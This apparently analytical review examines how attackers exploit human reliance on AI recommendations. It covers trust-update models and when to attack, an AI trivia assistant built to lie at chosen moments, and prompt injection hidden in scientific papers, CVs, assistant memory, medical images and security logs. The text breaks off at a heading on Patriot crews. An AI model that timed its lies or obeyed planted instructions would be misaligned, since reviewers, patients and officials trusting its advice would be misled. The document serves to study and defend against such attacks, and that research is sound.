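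The missing experiment would show the radiologists the same wrong diagnosis in three versions: with no reasoning, with GPT-4's own reasoning, and with reasoning rewritten to hide the error. If they entered the wrong diagnosis more often with the rewritten reasoning than with none, the wording would be responsible.

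## Does it matter when the errors come?

A reviewer may work with the same system for months, and its recent performance affects how closely she checks its recommendations. An attacker who controls when the errors appear can wait until she trusts the system, or can make it fail early so that she stops using it. Which attack does more harm depends on whether she or the system is the better judge, and on how long her distrust lasts.

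### Trust as a running score

In their 2025 paper on human factors, Fan and colleagues describe trust as a number that changes with experience:

new reliance = α × old reliance + (1 − α) × latest assessment

The latest assessment is the person's view of how well the AI just performed. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how firmly she keeps her earlier opinion. If the result reaches a threshold, she accepts the AI's next answer; otherwise, she decides alone. Fan and colleagues call this number reliance, but it is closer to trust, because it is her opinion of the AI, and she relies on the AI only when that opinion reaches the threshold.

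Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and her reliance starts at 0.8. She gives the AI 0.9 for a right answer and 0.1 for a wrong one.

| Her reliance | α = 0.2 | α = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| After a wrong answer | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| After a right answer | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| After another right answer | 0.87 | 0.75 |

With α at 0.2, one wrong answer removes most of her trust and one right answer restores it. With α at 0.8, her trust falls just below the threshold and recovers just as quickly. In both cases, she decides one task alone and then goes back to accepting the AI's answers.

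In the full model, the assessment also depends on the person's self-confidence and on the task's risk, complexity and urgency. Self-confidence lowers reliance on the AI, and urgency raises it. The effect of risk is less clear, since the paper cites research in which people used AI more when mistakes had serious consequences, but then assumes that they use it less. An attacker could also use these factors to choose when to attack. For example, Fan and colleagues expect people to skip their checks in emergency triage or real-time trading because they don't have time. The paper's analysis of attack timing, however, covers only the AI's record.

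### One attack, early or late

The analysis follows a person through a series of tasks. She trusts the AI at the start, and a single attack is enough to make her decide every later task herself. The formulas work for any error rates, so take ten tasks on which she is wrong 10% of the time, the AI is wrong 20% of the time, and an attacked answer is always wrong. If the attack comes on the first task, the mean error is

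(1 + 9 × 0.1) / 10 = 0.19.

If it comes on the last task, she has accepted the AI's answer on the other nine, and the mean error is

(1 + 9 × 0.2) / 10 = 0.28.

The late attack looks better for the attacker. The result reverses if the AI is more accurate than the person using it, for example if the person is wrong 20% of the time and the AI only 5%.

| Mean error over ten tasks | Person better (0.1 against 0.2) | AI better (0.2 against 0.05) |
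| --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Attack on the first task | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Attack on the last task | 0.28 | 0.145 |

The attack spoils exactly one of the ten tasks in every case, and the rest of the difference comes from who decides the other nine. When the person is the better judge, an early attack slightly lowers the mean error, from 0.20 with no attack to 0.19, because it discourages her from relying on the less accurate AI. When the AI is the better judge, an early attack destroys her trust and adds 0.23 to the mean error, more than twice the 0.095 that a late attack adds by exploiting that trust.

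Fan and colleagues' conclusion that waiting is beneficial assumes that people are more accurate than the AI. They defend this assumption as cautious, since people are still better at many tasks, such as driving and recognising objects. But when a person serves as a safeguard, the AI is often the more accurate of the two, since organisations tend to adopt a model because it does better than their staff.

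Using the mean error also assumes that the attacker wants to do as much harm as possible over the whole series. A fraudster with one false claim only needs the reviewer to trust the system on the day that claim arrives. In this model, the reviewer trusts the system as much on the first day as on the last. In practice, the fraudster would do better to wait, because a long run of good advice makes reviewers less watchful.

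### How long does distrust last?

The figures for an early attack assume that trust never comes back. Suppose instead that the person decides tasks 2 to 4 herself and then starts accepting the AI's answers again. In the case where she is the better judge, the mean error becomes

(1 + 3 × 0.1 + 6 × 0.2) / 10 = 0.25,

which is close to the 0.28 for a late attack. Where the AI is the better judge, the early attack now gives 0.19, still more than the 0.145 for a late one, but the gap has shrunk by two thirds.

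Fan and colleagues do let trust return when they analyse two attacks. They compare attacks on the first two tasks, on the last two, and on the first and last. With the person as the better judge, and trust returning after task 4 in the split case, their formulas give these results:

| Tasks attacked | Mean error | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First two | 0.19 | She has stopped trusting the AI before the second attack |
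| Last two | 0.27 | The attack on task 9 puts her on guard for task 10 |
| First and last | 0.33 | Her trust recovers in between, so both attacks work |

Two attacks at the end do slightly less harm than one (0.27 against 0.28), because the first makes the second less effective. Splitting the attacks between the first task and task 10 does the most harm, but only because the analysis models the person's trust differently in this case. She never trusts the AI again after a lone attack on the first task, but her trust recovers from the same attack if another will follow on task 10. She cannot know that a second attack is coming, so her trust should change in the same way in both cases.

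The choice of α doesn't remove the inconsistency. Fan and colleagues assume a low α so that one attack is enough to break trust, but a low α also lets trust return quickly, as the illustration with 0.2 showed. For distrust to last, the person must stop giving the AI credit for its right answers. That is quite possible, since someone who has given up on the AI may stop looking at its recommendations, and then she couldn't find out that it had become reliable again.

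### What the simulation adds

Fan and colleagues also simulated series of ten tasks with zero to ten attacks. The simulated person was right 90% of the time and the AI 80%. Reliance started at 0.8, with a threshold of 0.7. They set α to 0.8, so this person changed her mind slowly, unlike the one in their analysis.

The best-timed pair of attacks caused more errors than any larger number of attacks. Beyond two attacks, the number of errors levelled off or fell because the person stopped relying on the AI, so further false answers had no effect. Fan and colleagues conclude that an attacker gains more from a few well-spaced attacks than from many.

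The way the simulation updates trust probably contributes to this result. A person who distrusts the AI and overrides it gives it a random score between 0 and 0.3. In other cases, the score is between 0.7 and 1. An override therefore lowers trust further, which leads to more overrides. Real people may behave like this, but the simulation assumes it, so it cannot be evidence for it.

For a closer look at pairs of attacks, the researchers fixed the scores at 0.3 for an attacked task and 0.7 for any other. Attacks on the first and last tasks again did the most harm, and consecutive attacks the least. These settings leave very little margin. If the AI's record is all that counts, an attack on the first task takes reliance from 0.8 to

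0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70,

which is exactly the threshold, so the person goes on trusting the AI. Had the score for an attacked task been 0.25, reliance would have fallen to 0.69. Ordinary tasks, which score 0.7, could then have brought it ever closer to 0.7 but never back to it, and the attack on the last task would have failed. The advantage of spacing attacks out is plausible, but it depends on people forgiving the first error in time for the second.

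The researchers then varied the accuracy of the AI and of the person from 0.2 to 0.8, and the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. Errors became more common when either one was less accurate, though the person's accuracy mattered more. They also became more common when the threshold was low, because the person then trusted the AI readily. The best number of attacks changed only slightly with the AI's accuracy.

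Fan and colleagues interpret these tests as showing where such systems are vulnerable, but their attack score counts every error, whether or not the attacker caused it. A person who trusts an AI that is right 20% of the time has a mean error of 0.8 even without an attack. To measure the attacker's contribution, one would have to subtract the errors that would have happened anyway. The advice to be slow to trust works when the person is right more often than the AI, but when the AI is right more often, a high threshold for trust makes the person reject good advice even without an attack.

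### Errors that people notice

In their bird experiment, Lu and colleagues tested on real people whether early errors affect later reliance. In the paper, the "timing" of attacks refers to which photographs the attacker altered, not whether the attacks came early or late. The researchers measured reliance on photographs that came after all the attacks.

The participants had to choose among nine kinds of bird, with help from a model that was right about 96% of the time when nobody attacked it. For each photograph, they gave their own answer, saw the model's, and then gave a final answer. Those who had seen the model fail on birds they were sure about relied on it less afterwards than those who had seen it fail on random birds. In a survey between the two stages, they also tended to rate it as less reliable, less competent and harder to understand.

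The size of the model's errors made no clear difference. In half of the groups, the researchers made the model name a random wrong bird, and in the other half, the bird that its image analysis rated as least similar. They suspect that the software measures similarity differently from people, so the answers meant to be absurd did not look that way.

The model was right on all ten of the later photographs, so some distrust outlasted the errors. But the measure is an average over the ten, which can't show whether distrust was fading by the end. The calculation of 0.19 assumes that an early attack has a lasting effect, and this result doesn't settle whether it does.

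The experiment is more informative about what makes up the "latest assessment" in the update rule. Earlier research by Lu and Yin found that people judge a model by whether it agrees with them on cases they feel sure about. An error on such a case lowers their trust even if nobody tells them the right answer. An error on a case they are unsure about may pass as a right answer and leave their trust intact. If a reviewer notices none of the errors, the attacker can corrupt all ten tasks without changing the reviewer's trust. In the explanation study by Fan and colleagues, trust fell only slightly although three quarters of the answers were wrong, which suggests that people can miss a great many errors.

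### A program that decides when to attack

Lu and colleagues also built a program that chooses, before each photograph, whether to attack the AI model. The program estimates how much the person trusts the AI from whether they accept the AI's answers. It does this with a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that infers an unseen state from visible behaviour. It updates its estimate after every decision and looks up to two tasks ahead.

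The program earned 0.5 points each time the person rejected the AI's answer and lost points for each attack. This penalty might represent the risk of discovery. With a penalty of 0.1 points, an attack is worthwhile if it leads to at least 0.2 extra rejections on average, counting later tasks. With a penalty of 0.3 points, it must lead to at least 0.6.

The researchers compared the program with four simpler strategies: never attacking, attacking half the time at random, attacking whenever people were likely to feel sure, and always attacking. The targets were simulated people, in groups of 50, with 20 photographs per person. When the penalty for each attack was small, the program did about as well as always attacking. When the penalty was very large, it did about as well as never attacking. At moderate penalties, it did better than all four strategies.

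In the first test, the simulated people came from a hidden Markov model fitted to the real participants' behaviour. This favoured the program, which uses the same kind of model to infer trust. In the second, the researchers wrote the behaviour by hand. Half of the simulated people were sceptics who seldom accepted the AI's answers, and half accepted most answers unless the AI was obviously wrong. The program won again, but these people's chance of accepting an answer depended only on the current photograph, not on earlier ones, so the program must have gained by working out which type of person it faced rather than by wearing down anyone's trust.

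The program earned points whenever a person rejected the AI's answer, even if that answer was wrong and the person was right to reject it. Suppose the program attacks a photograph of a gull, the model labels it a sparrow, and the person ignores the model and answers "gull". The attacker gets 0.5 points although the final decision is correct. The score is a reasonable measure of lost reliance, but not of bad decisions. The two differ most on easy cases, where people can manage without the AI and where the heuristic strategy sent all its attacks.

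### An assistant that chose when to lie

*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) tested an attacker of this kind on people. Seventy-five university students, in 25 teams of three, played 25 rounds of a trivia game in person. Each team had an AI assistant and did not know it was hostile. In every round, the team chose a difficulty level and each player answered alone. The players then saw the assistant's answer, discussed the question, and divided points among themselves and the assistant according to whose answer they trusted. The team scored the points it had placed on members with the right answer, which was then shown on the screen.

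In the first ten rounds the assistant was honest, meaning only that it had no strategy, and it was right 75% of the time. In each of the remaining 15, it decided whether to lie, with access to the correct answer and each player's answer. When it lied, it gave the same answer as the player who had been most accurate so far, provided that player was wrong in that round. To simplify planning, the researchers had it always tell the truth when all three players were right and give a wrong answer when all three were wrong.

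To plan its lies, the assistant needed a forecast of how the team would divide its points. The researchers tried two. One came from psychology and counts successes and failures. In its simplest form, with both counting equally, the average trust is

(1 + successes) / (2 + successes + failures).

In a model that counts right and wrong answers, a long good record protects the attacker because each new lie lowers trust less. After eight right answers and two wrong ones, trust is 9/12, or 0.75, and three lies lower it to 9/15, or 0.60. After 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, the same three lies lower it only from 0.79 to 0.77. With Fan and colleagues' rule and a low α, by contrast, only the last few tasks matter.

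The other forecast came from a small neural network trained on data from the game. It used each member's accuracy over the last five rounds as input and planned five rounds ahead.

| Attacker | Teams | Effect on the average score per round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neural network | 13 | Lower than in the honest phase (p < 0.01) |
| Psychological model | 12 | Lower, but not significantly (p = 0.12) |

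The neural network also did significantly more damage than the psychological model (p < 0.05). Musaffar and colleagues write that both attackers harmed the teams, but a p-value of 0.12 is too high to support that claim for the psychological model. With 12 teams, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, so it doesn't show that the psychological model was harmless either.

In the 2025 version of *Learning to Lie*, the psychological model predicted the division of points less accurately than assuming equal shares for everyone. The 2026 conference version, which has a new subtitle, describes this model more favourably. Its abstract still ranks the neural network first as a predictor but adds that the psychological model "does not lag too far behind". Better predictions of behaviour would not by themselves show that the psychological model's attacks worked.

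### What the lower scores can show

The researchers compared each team's last 15 rounds with its first 10. This controls for differences between teams, but it doesn't show how a team with an honest assistant for all 25 rounds would have scored. Tiredness or boredom might have lowered scores anyway. Harder questions are an unlikely explanation. In the 375 rounds that the paper breaks down, equivalent to 15 teams, hard questions made up 47% of the first phase and 49% of the second, and average accuracy rose slightly, from about 42% to 45%.

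The effect of the lies' timing is harder to determine. Any assistant that is right less often will lower the score, even if it lies at random. If the players were right 42% of the time and a team spread its points evenly over its four members, about half of the points would go to right answers with the honest assistant. The figure would be 42% with no assistant and about 32% with one that was always wrong. To isolate the effect of timing, the researchers would have needed another group of teams whose assistant told the same number of lies at random moments. The comparison between the two attackers comes closest to this test, but one of them may have lied more than the other.

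Under the neural network's attack, the teams gave steadily fewer points to the assistant's answer as the game went on (p < 0.001 for the trend). Musaffar and colleagues conclude that people learn to distrust an unreliable AI, but only after it has done considerable harm. The loss of trust may have added to the harm. The honest assistant had been far better at the game than the average student, so whenever the hostile one gave a correct answer to a team that no longer trusted it, the team lost points it would once have won.

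The players were slower to learn about each other, and did not clearly shift their points towards their best player or away from their worst. The researchers suggest that when the assistant's lie agrees with the best player, it may damage that player's standing as well as the assistant's. They also think the players may have been too similar in skill to tell apart.

### When the right answer comes late

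The trivia teams learned the right answer after every round, while an official who approves benefit claims seldom learns it at all. The update rule shows how much this matters. In the case where the person is the better judge, an attacker who strikes from the first task onwards gets one success if she learns of each error at once, and the mean error is 0.19. If she learns nothing until after task 5, the attacker can corrupt all five tasks before her trust falls:

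(5 + 5 × 0.1) / 10 = 0.55.

Musaffar and colleagues also expect more damage where feedback is slow. But they believe their attack would mostly fail outside the laboratory, because the program needs an accurate record of who was right, and the outcomes of real tasks are often delayed or ambiguous. Slow feedback does make it harder for an attacker to learn how the team behaves. It is less of a problem for an attacker who planted the errors, because he knows which recommendations are wrong long before the reviewer does.

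### Would another AI do better?

The researchers also gave the recorded games to four language models and asked each to divide the points in the team's place. They included who had been right in earlier rounds, the current answers and the players' chat, but left out the questions because the models might have learned the answers in training. They also warned the models that a teammate might be giving wrong answers on purpose.

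All four models scored significantly lower in the rounds with the hostile assistant. Over the whole game, DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better than the students and the other three slightly worse. The scores of DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models that reason step by step before they answer, fell the most, partly because they had done best while the assistant was honest. The researchers suggest that an early mistake may grow as the reasoning proceeds, but they did not test this.

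These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones might cope better. The damage is hard to measure here too, because anyone's score drops when the assistant is right less often. But the models were in much the same position as a reviewer who knows a system's track record and cannot check its answer. Until the attack began, that record gave them good reason to trust the assistant.

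## How can an outsider influence what the system recommends?

Musaffar and colleagues built their trivia assistant to give false answers. Few attackers have that much control over an AI system, but many can supply something it reads, such as a scientific paper, a CV or a web page. If words in that material can change the recommendation, the attacker doesn't need to control the system itself.

### How prompt injection works

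In a prompt injection attack, an outsider places text in material that an AI system reads, and the system treats that text as an instruction. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a language model usually receives its task and the material to work on as a single input. When a recruiter asks for a summary of a CV, the request and the CV arrive together. The model has no fully reliable way to tell which words came from the recruiter and which from the applicant, so it may follow an instruction that the applicant has hidden in the CV.

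Anyone who can influence what an AI agent reads may be able to steer it. Dykstra points out that manipulating a human colleague takes social engineering, which organisations recognise as an attack and train their staff to resist. Allahbakhsh and colleagues compare some attacks on AI agents to an older security problem, the "confused deputy", in which an outsider tricks a program into misusing its legitimate authority. An AI adviser may have no authority to act, but the person who reads its advice trusts it.

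Most experiments on prompt injection stop once the recommendation has changed, and never test whether a person acts on it.

### Hidden instructions in scientific papers

Journals and conferences ask other scientists to review a paper before accepting it. Some reviewers give the paper to a chatbot and base their review on its answer, which gives authors a reason to write for the chatbot as well as the reviewer.

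In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers had hidden instructions to AI systems in papers posted on arXiv, a public server for manuscripts. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) identified 18 such papers. Ten contained instructions to write a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The instructions in the other three specified which strengths to praise and which trivial faults to mention. A person looking at the page would not have seen these instructions.

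The papers came mostly from computer science departments at 14 universities in eight countries, according to The Decoder. A professor at KAIST in South Korea called the practice unacceptable and announced that one paper would be withdrawn. Waseda University in Japan defended it as a response to reviewers who use AI. Lin rejects this defence because the instructions all favoured the author, whereas a trap could have asked for something useless to the author, such as a review of a different paper. The near-identical wording suggests to him that authors were copying one another.

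Eighteen is a minimum, because a search of public papers would miss any instruction that authors hid in the version they submitted for review and deleted before posting the paper publicly.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) ruled that hiding such an instruction is scientific misconduct, even though it had forbidden its 2025 reviewers to use AI for their reviews. ICML's *Publication Ethics* compares it to offering a bribe to a reviewer who isn't allowed to take one. ICML learned of the problem after deciding which papers to accept, then found "a handful" of accepted papers with hidden instructions. It did not reject them because the conference was about a week away, but it reported their authors to its oversight committee and board. The papers' acceptance doesn't show that the instructions worked, since ICML doesn't say how many rejected papers contained them or whether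 any reviewer gave the accepted ones to an AI.

Lin reports that Elsevier prohibited AI use in peer review, while Springer Nature and Wiley allowed limited use if reviewers disclosed it. Smithsonian Magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers* reports that authors withdrew several of the papers with hidden messages from conferences or asked for their removal from the server.

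### Do hidden instructions raise the scores?

Instructions injected into a paper can raise the score an AI reviewer gives it, but the effect depends heavily on the model. Lin cites an experiment in which injected text raised the average AI score from 5.34 to 7.99. *Publish to Perish* (2025) reports a simple test of one of the instructions found in real papers, which showed no clear benefit because the model already rated the paper very highly without it. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, examined about 1,000 AI reviews and found that simple injections pushed acceptance as high as 100%, but that many models recommended acceptance more than 95% of the time anyway.

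Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, ran a larger comparison, with 12 models and 898 papers from two machine learning conferences. In each paper they placed one instruction that looked to a person like an ordinary notice, such as copyright information, but that the software read as a request for a positive review. They then counted how many of the papers that a model had originally scored below 8 out of 10 now reached 8, which they treat as the acceptance level.

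The table shows the results for four of the models on papers from the 2025 ICLR conference. The last column, calculated from the published figures, shows the share of all papers that the instruction raised above the acceptance threshold.

| Model | Papers already at 8 or more | Of the rest, lifted to 8 or more | Lifted, as a share of all papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 86.7% | 62.6% | 8.3% |
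| GPT-4o-mini | 40.3% | 25.8% | 15.4% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 19.5% | 3.8% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Gemini-3-Flash gave high scores to nearly every paper even before the attack, so the middle column, where it looks the most vulnerable, overstates the attack's effect on it. The attack affected more papers with GPT-4o-mini, an older and stricter model. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, was stricter still, and its scores hardly changed.

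The results also varied between conferences in ways the study doesn't explain. With GPT-4o-mini, the same instruction lifted about 92% of the lower-scoring papers from ICLR 2023, but only 26% of those from ICLR 2025. A test on one set of papers is therefore a poor guide to how a model will behave on another.

Li and colleagues also report that the injection softened the written criticism. About a third of GPT-5.4's reviews contained fewer negative phrases afterwards, although its scores barely changed. Some of that may be chance, because any change to a paper can alter the wording of an AI review, and the researchers don't report how many reviews became more negative.

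A reviewer would have trouble spotting a manipulated review from its content. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) found that AI reviews covered almost exactly the same topics with and without injected instructions. The reliable check is to read the paper and judge whether it deserves the praise, but this is the work the reviewer was using the AI to reduce. The wording of the reviewer's request may also affect whether hidden instructions work. When Lin explicitly asked a chatbot for critical comments, the hidden instructions he tried did not change its answer.

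Authors can also influence an AI reviewer without hiding anything. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a study in which rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI scores by an average of 0.45 points. In another study, AI-generated papers that reported no real experiments received favourable AI reviews. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) argues that developers can patch the weakness that hidden text exploits, but that sensitivity to presentation is part of how these systems evaluate papers. Improving a paper's presentation is also harder to forbid than hiding text, because authors are supposed to write well.

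### Did any reviewer's decision change?

None of these experiments recorded the score a human reviewer submitted after seeing a manipulated AI review. The best evidence about this human step comes from the organisers of ICML 2026, who used hidden instructions themselves to catch reviewers who broke the rules.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers hid an instruction in every submitted paper for any AI system to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any given pair was below one in ten billion. In tests before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time.

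Among ICML reviewers who had agreed not to use AI, 506 submitted a total of 795 reviews with the planted phrases, about 1% of all the reviews the conference received. ICML deleted those reviews. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were reviewing as a condition of submitting their own work, and ICML rejected their 497 papers.

This shows that text planted by a third party can pass through an AI system into a professional's signed judgement, as it did hundreds of times in a real review process. The reviewers either did not notice the phrases or saw no reason to remove them. But the phrases were harmless, and a reviewer who overlooks an odd phrase might still notice undeserved praise or a score that seems too high. These reviewers were also breaking a promise, so they may have been less careful than most. Agarwal and colleagues say the method probably catches only the most careless use of AI, where someone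 gives it the file and pastes in its answer.

There is separate evidence that AI affects reviewers' decisions even when nobody is attacking it. Li and colleagues cite a randomised study in which optional AI feedback led 27% of ICLR reviewers to revise their assessments, and another study that linked AI-assisted reviews to higher scores and acceptance rates. Together with the ICML result, this makes it likely that hidden instructions have changed some decisions, but nobody has identified a specific case. According to its *LLM Policy*, ICML planned to compare outcomes under its two policies, one that banned AI and one that allowed limited use. That comparison could show how AI assistance affects reviews, but not the added effect of hidden instructions.

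One reviewer did reject a paper because of hidden text, but the text's writers had not intended that. NeurIPS, another machine learning conference, planted its own hidden instructions in papers in 2026. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) describes how Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, found them when he converted a paper to another file format. He assumed the authors were cheating and rejected the paper, but withdrew the rejection after he found hidden text in a second paper and saw other researchers discussing it online. An attacker who could plant such text in a rival's paper might get it rejected even if the reviewer used no AI.

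### Hidden text in CVs

Job applicants have a similar reason to write for software. Zhang and colleagues analysed 196,682 CVs collected by hireEZ, a recruitment software company, and found hidden text meant to influence the screening in about 1% of them. The share rose sharply in 2024 and then fell slightly, but the number of CVs with hidden text kept growing because people submitted more CVs overall.

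Over 90% of these CVs contained no instruction, only hidden extra content such as lists of made-up skills or experience. Zhang and colleagues count this as prompt injection, but under the narrower definition used here it is closer to false evidence. The distinction matters because a model that ignored all instructions from strangers could still treat the hidden skills as real. Some applicants may not have had language models in mind, since part of the collection goes back six and a half years and hidden keywords also work on older software that counts matching words.

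Applicants who add hidden text are trying to influence the recruiter, who decides whom to interview from an AI summary or ranking. If a summary credits an applicant with a skill that appears nowhere on the visible page, the recruiter can catch it by comparing the two. But if the hidden text pushes an honest applicant too far down the ranking for her to see, she has no chance to notice the error. The study measured how often applicants tried this, but not whether it got any of them an interview.

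### Preferences planted in AI assistants

Many AI assistants can store facts and preferences and use them in later conversations. An outsider who can add an entry to this memory may influence advice that the user asks for weeks later, on a page or subject unrelated to the entry's source.

Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes companies that tried to influence what AI assistants recommend. They put buttons on their websites that offered to summarise a page with AI. Clicking one opened the user's own assistant with a request already filled in, asking it to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies in links seen in email traffic. All were real businesses, including some in health and finance and one that sold security products. Ready-made tools for adding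 these buttons were freely available.

The instruction goes through the user's own account, so the assistant may store it as the user's preference. In a hypothetical example from Microsoft's report, a finance director clicks such a button, asks the assistant weeks later to compare suppliers of computing services, and signs a contract worth millions with the one it recommends. The report's other scenarios are also hypothetical, including one in which a business owner loses the company's reserves on cryptocurrency.

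Microsoft observed a set of attempts and reports that their success varied between assistants and over time. It could no longer reproduce some earlier problems in its own product, Copilot. It doesn't say how many people clicked the links, how many assistants stored the entry, or whether any later recommendation changed, and it documents no purchase or other decision that turned out differently. Microsoft also sells tools that detect these links, which is a reason to treat its more dramatic examples with some caution.

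Users can protect themselves by checking their assistant's saved entries, which many assistants list. Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and give references. Independent references would help more than the explanation, which the planted preference may have shaped. But most people will check only if something makes them suspicious, and a plausible recommendation for a well-known kind of product is unlikely to do that.

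Some website owners leave instructions for any AI system that reads the page. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found examples on public websites, including text that applied only if the reader was an AI, demands that the answer contain certain phrases, and a hidden promotion of a job candidate. These examples show that people are trying to influence AI recommendations in ordinary commerce. The researchers can't tell how often this works, because they see the page but not the conversation in which someone asks for advice.

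### Medical advice and altered scans

Medicine has the clearest experimental evidence that tampering can change an expert's decision, though it comes from altered scans rather than injected instructions.

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (2025), Lee, Jun and colleagues simulated conversations between patients and chatbots. Half of the conversations included injected text meant to push the chatbot towards a harmful recommendation, such as a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy. The chatbot gave the recommendation the attacker wanted in 102 of these 108 conversations. Because the patients were simulated, the study didn't measure how many people would have followed the advice. A real patient could ask a doctor or pharmacist before taking the drug, though people often consult a chatbot because they can't easily reach one.

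Images can carry instructions too. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Vision Language Models in Oncology*, hid text in medical images that was too faint for a person to notice easily. In 594 attempts on four models that can interpret images, all four proved vulnerable. Reading the image herself gives the doctor a good defence, because the faint text does not hide the tumour that the model fails to report. The experiment did not test whether doctors would do so.

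An attacker who alters a medical scan can mislead both the screening software and the radiologist, who then may not catch the software's mistake. *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) used image-generating software to add lung tumours to real CT scans or remove them. Three radiologists, unaware of the tampering, diagnosed cancer in 99% of the scans with an added tumour and missed it in 94% of those with a tumour removed. Even after being told that some scans were fake, they were fooled by the added tumours 60% of the time and by the removals 87% of the time. The altered scans also fooled a lung cancer screening program.

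In a later experiment, radiologists looked for the tampering. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A Machine and Human Reader Study on AI Diagnosis Model Safety*, altered mammograms so that a diagnostic program changed its answer in 69.1% of the cases it had got right. Five radiologists identified between 29% and 71% of the altered images. Their results varied so much that a hospital could not rely on whichever radiologist was on duty to spot tampering.

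These attacks are harder to carry out than hiding text in a manuscript, because the attacker has to get access to the image between the scanner and the screen. The 2019 researchers showed this was possible by intercepting scans in a working hospital, with its permission. The experiments are old for this field, and image-generating software has improved greatly since.

In both experiments, the attacker had changed the scan that the radiologist would use to check the software's answer. Spending longer on the scan would help only if the tampering left visible traces. Otherwise, she would need evidence from outside the altered file, such as an earlier scan, a biopsy or a repeat examination. The software's agreement with her would add very little evidence, since both conclusions would be based on the same false image. Neither experiment measured whether the software's answer made the radiologists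 more confident, but agreement with an AI seems to reassure doctors in other settings.

### When the intruder's own activity is the input

A security analyst's AI assistant has to read material written by intruders in order to assess it. Intruders leave traces in emails, file names and computer logs, and can choose some of the words in those traces. A journal could reject any paper that contains hidden text, but a security team that discarded every record an outsider may have influenced would also discard the evidence of the attack.

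The case for this threat rests mostly on argument. Allahbakhsh and colleagues describe a security desk where planted text leads the assistant to downgrade a serious alert, but this is an illustration, not an experiment. The papers on peer review and medical advice make the threat plausible because they show language models following instructions hidden in the material they were assessing. But they used different models and tasks, so their success rates can't be applied to an alert-sorting system. The sources reviewed here include no documented case of an analyst closing a real alert because an intruder had manipulated the assistant.

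An intruder may find it harder to hide a break-in that triggers several alerts. Suppose it triggers five, and the planted text has a 70% chance of getting each one downgraded. If those chances were independent, the intruder would get all five past the assistant only about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). They probably aren't independent, because text that works on one alert is likely to work on similar ones. If the text either works on all five or fails on all five, the intruder's chance stays at 70%. Several alerts therefore protect the analyst much better if they come from different kinds of evidence, and if software that never reads the planted text handles some of them.

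The analyst could check a downgraded alert against the original record, which should still contain signs of the break-in, but whether she does depends largely on how the alert looks to her. Dykstra observes that people signal the limits of their understanding by hedging or asking for help, while current AI systems write with much the same fluency whether or not they have good grounds. So the assistant's summary of a manipulated alert may read just like its summary of a harmless one.

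Even after a missed break-in, investigators may struggle to tell an attack on the assistant from an ordinary mistake. Allahbakhsh and colleagues warn against treating every harmful AI output as a successful attack, and ask for evidence that the attacker's actions could feasibly have produced it. For an alert assistant, investigators would need to keep a copy of exactly what it read and what it recommended, and run the same case several times with the suspicious text removed. To find out why the analyst accepted the recommendation, they would also need a record of what she saw and which evidence she opened before she closed the case.

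## What happens when the recommendation is a military target?

An enemy controls much of what an army's sensors record, such as the positions of the enemy's vehicles and the radio signals they send, much as an intruder writes some of the text that a security assistant reads. Accepting a wrong recommendation can kill people, and nobody can undo that. Evidence about real failures comes from official reviews, anonymous officials and journalists. Most of it concerns accidents, and it often leaves the software's contribution unclear.

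### From sensor data to an approved strike

The Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon, combines satellite images and other sensor data with intelligence on enemy forces. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) describes how the system scans images for troop movements and possible targets, then turns a threat into a plan by comparing the available weapons and giving a commander options. Between these steps, staff check whether each target fits the aims of the operation. Specialist teams may also look for civilians nearby and suggest less dangerous ways to strike. The commander then approves or refuses.

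Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the system, describes Maven's screen in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026) as "Google Earth for war". It shows a map of white dots, each with coordinates, elevation, a description of what is there, and whether it is friend or foe. An officer who approves strikes from this map sees "foe" beside a dot. That label might summarise drone video from that morning or a database entry from ten years ago, and public descriptions don't cover how clearly the screen distinguishes the two. To check the label independently, the officer would have to look at recent images or ask someone who has.

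In a clip from the same broadcast, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that 50 to 100 people once needed six months to plan about 1,000 targets for the second Gulf War, and that one person had now done the equivalent work for twice as many in two weeks. If that person worked 12 hours every day, each target got an average of about five minutes. Sankar was promoting his own product, and he was talking about planning, not final approval. But *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a similar reduction in staff: 20 US soldiers using Maven matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. Some of the people no longer needed may have been the ones who noticed when two sources disagreed.

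### Why Patriot crews shot down allied aircraft

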